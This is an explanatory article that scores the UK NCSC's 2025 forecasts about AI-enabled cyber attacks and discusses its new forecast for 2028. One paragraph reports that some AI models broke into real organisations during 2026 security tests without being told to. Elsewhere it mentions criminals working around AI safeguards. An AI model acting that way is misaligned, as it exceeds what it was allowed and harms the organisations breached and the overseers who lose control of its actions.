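Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. To judge the NCSC fairly, we would need its average score over many forecasts. If it called 20 events unlikely, five to seven of them should happen.

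### How the 2025 forecasts have turned out

In May 2025, the NCSC published its main forecasts for the period to 2027. Several don't describe a measurable event, so the right-hand column below relies partly on judgement.

| Forecast | Expression | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most significant development will be AI help in finding and exploiting flaws | Highly likely | Well supported by tests and by the surge in discoveries |
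| AI will further shorten the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation | Almost certain | Probably right, but AI's contribution is hard to measure |
| AI will enhance existing methods rather than create new kinds of threat | Highly likely | Right so far |
| Skilled criminals will work on getting around safeguards in order to sell AI tools as a service | Highly likely | Researchers found no serious tools of this kind on forums by July 2026 |
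| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Has not happened |
| Attackers will develop fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | One possible real case |

In simulations relevant to the forecast about fully automated attacks, the strongest models can now take over a company network without help. But the models that beat AISI's hardest network started inside it, so they did not carry out the whole attack.

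Some AI models also broke into real organisations during security tests in 2026 without being told to. Whitehouse called these events a "serious reminder" of the risks, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). But they were accidents, and in most cases the models used basic methods.

The best evidence against the NCSC's forecast is the apparently fully automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers that Google reported in November 2026. If Google is right, and if finding and using a new flaw counts as advanced, the event that the NCSC called unlikely happened before 2027. That would count against the forecast, but a single unlikely event can happen even when the forecast was sound.

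The NCSC also wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", this time without giving a probability. Google's account contradicts that statement much more directly. Almost a year after the forecast, Whitehouse was still warning mainly about AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", The Record reported. The NCSC did allow for being wrong, writing in its 2025 assessment that "technical surprise is likely".

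Another of its judgements has proved less accurate. The NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states with enough money, expertise and training data could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. Instead, some of the greatest advances came in general-purpose models that companies sell to the public. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had probably used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, and by October an open-weight model could take over some simulated networks for about $42. States may still make the best use of AI, but other attackers can clearly use it for difficult work too.

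The NCSC's older forecast is even harder to assess, although the period it covered has ended. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Nationally significant incidents in the UK more than doubled in the year to August 2025, which fits the forecast. But the total number of incidents needing the agency's support hardly changed, and neither count separates attacks that involved AI from those that didn't.

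The 2025 assessment also predicted a "digital divide" between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury have since made a similar forecast, warning in a joint statement that firms that had spent too little on basic security were "likely to become progressively more exposed". They did not say how they would measure this exposure.

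### The forecast for 2028

In his June 2026 lecture, Horne shared a new NCSC judgement that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure's outdated technology at scale. The NCSC uses "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 75%.

This forecast could come true with less of a technical breakthrough than the one about fully automated attacks. The flaws are already public, and many of the systems no longer get patches. Attackers would mainly need to find vulnerable systems and adapt exploits to them, and models can already help with both.

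RUSI, the defence think tank that hosted the lecture, confirms that the agency's count of 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure covered the year to May 2026, not five months. The count does not show how many of the incidents involved AI or outdated technology, so it cannot serve as a baseline for the forecast.

The NCSC could make the new forecast easier to check by saying how many attacks would count as "at scale" and what evidence of AI use it would accept. Even then, the forecast could turn out wrong because operators acted on it by replacing their outdated systems or cutting them off from the internet, as the agencies advise.
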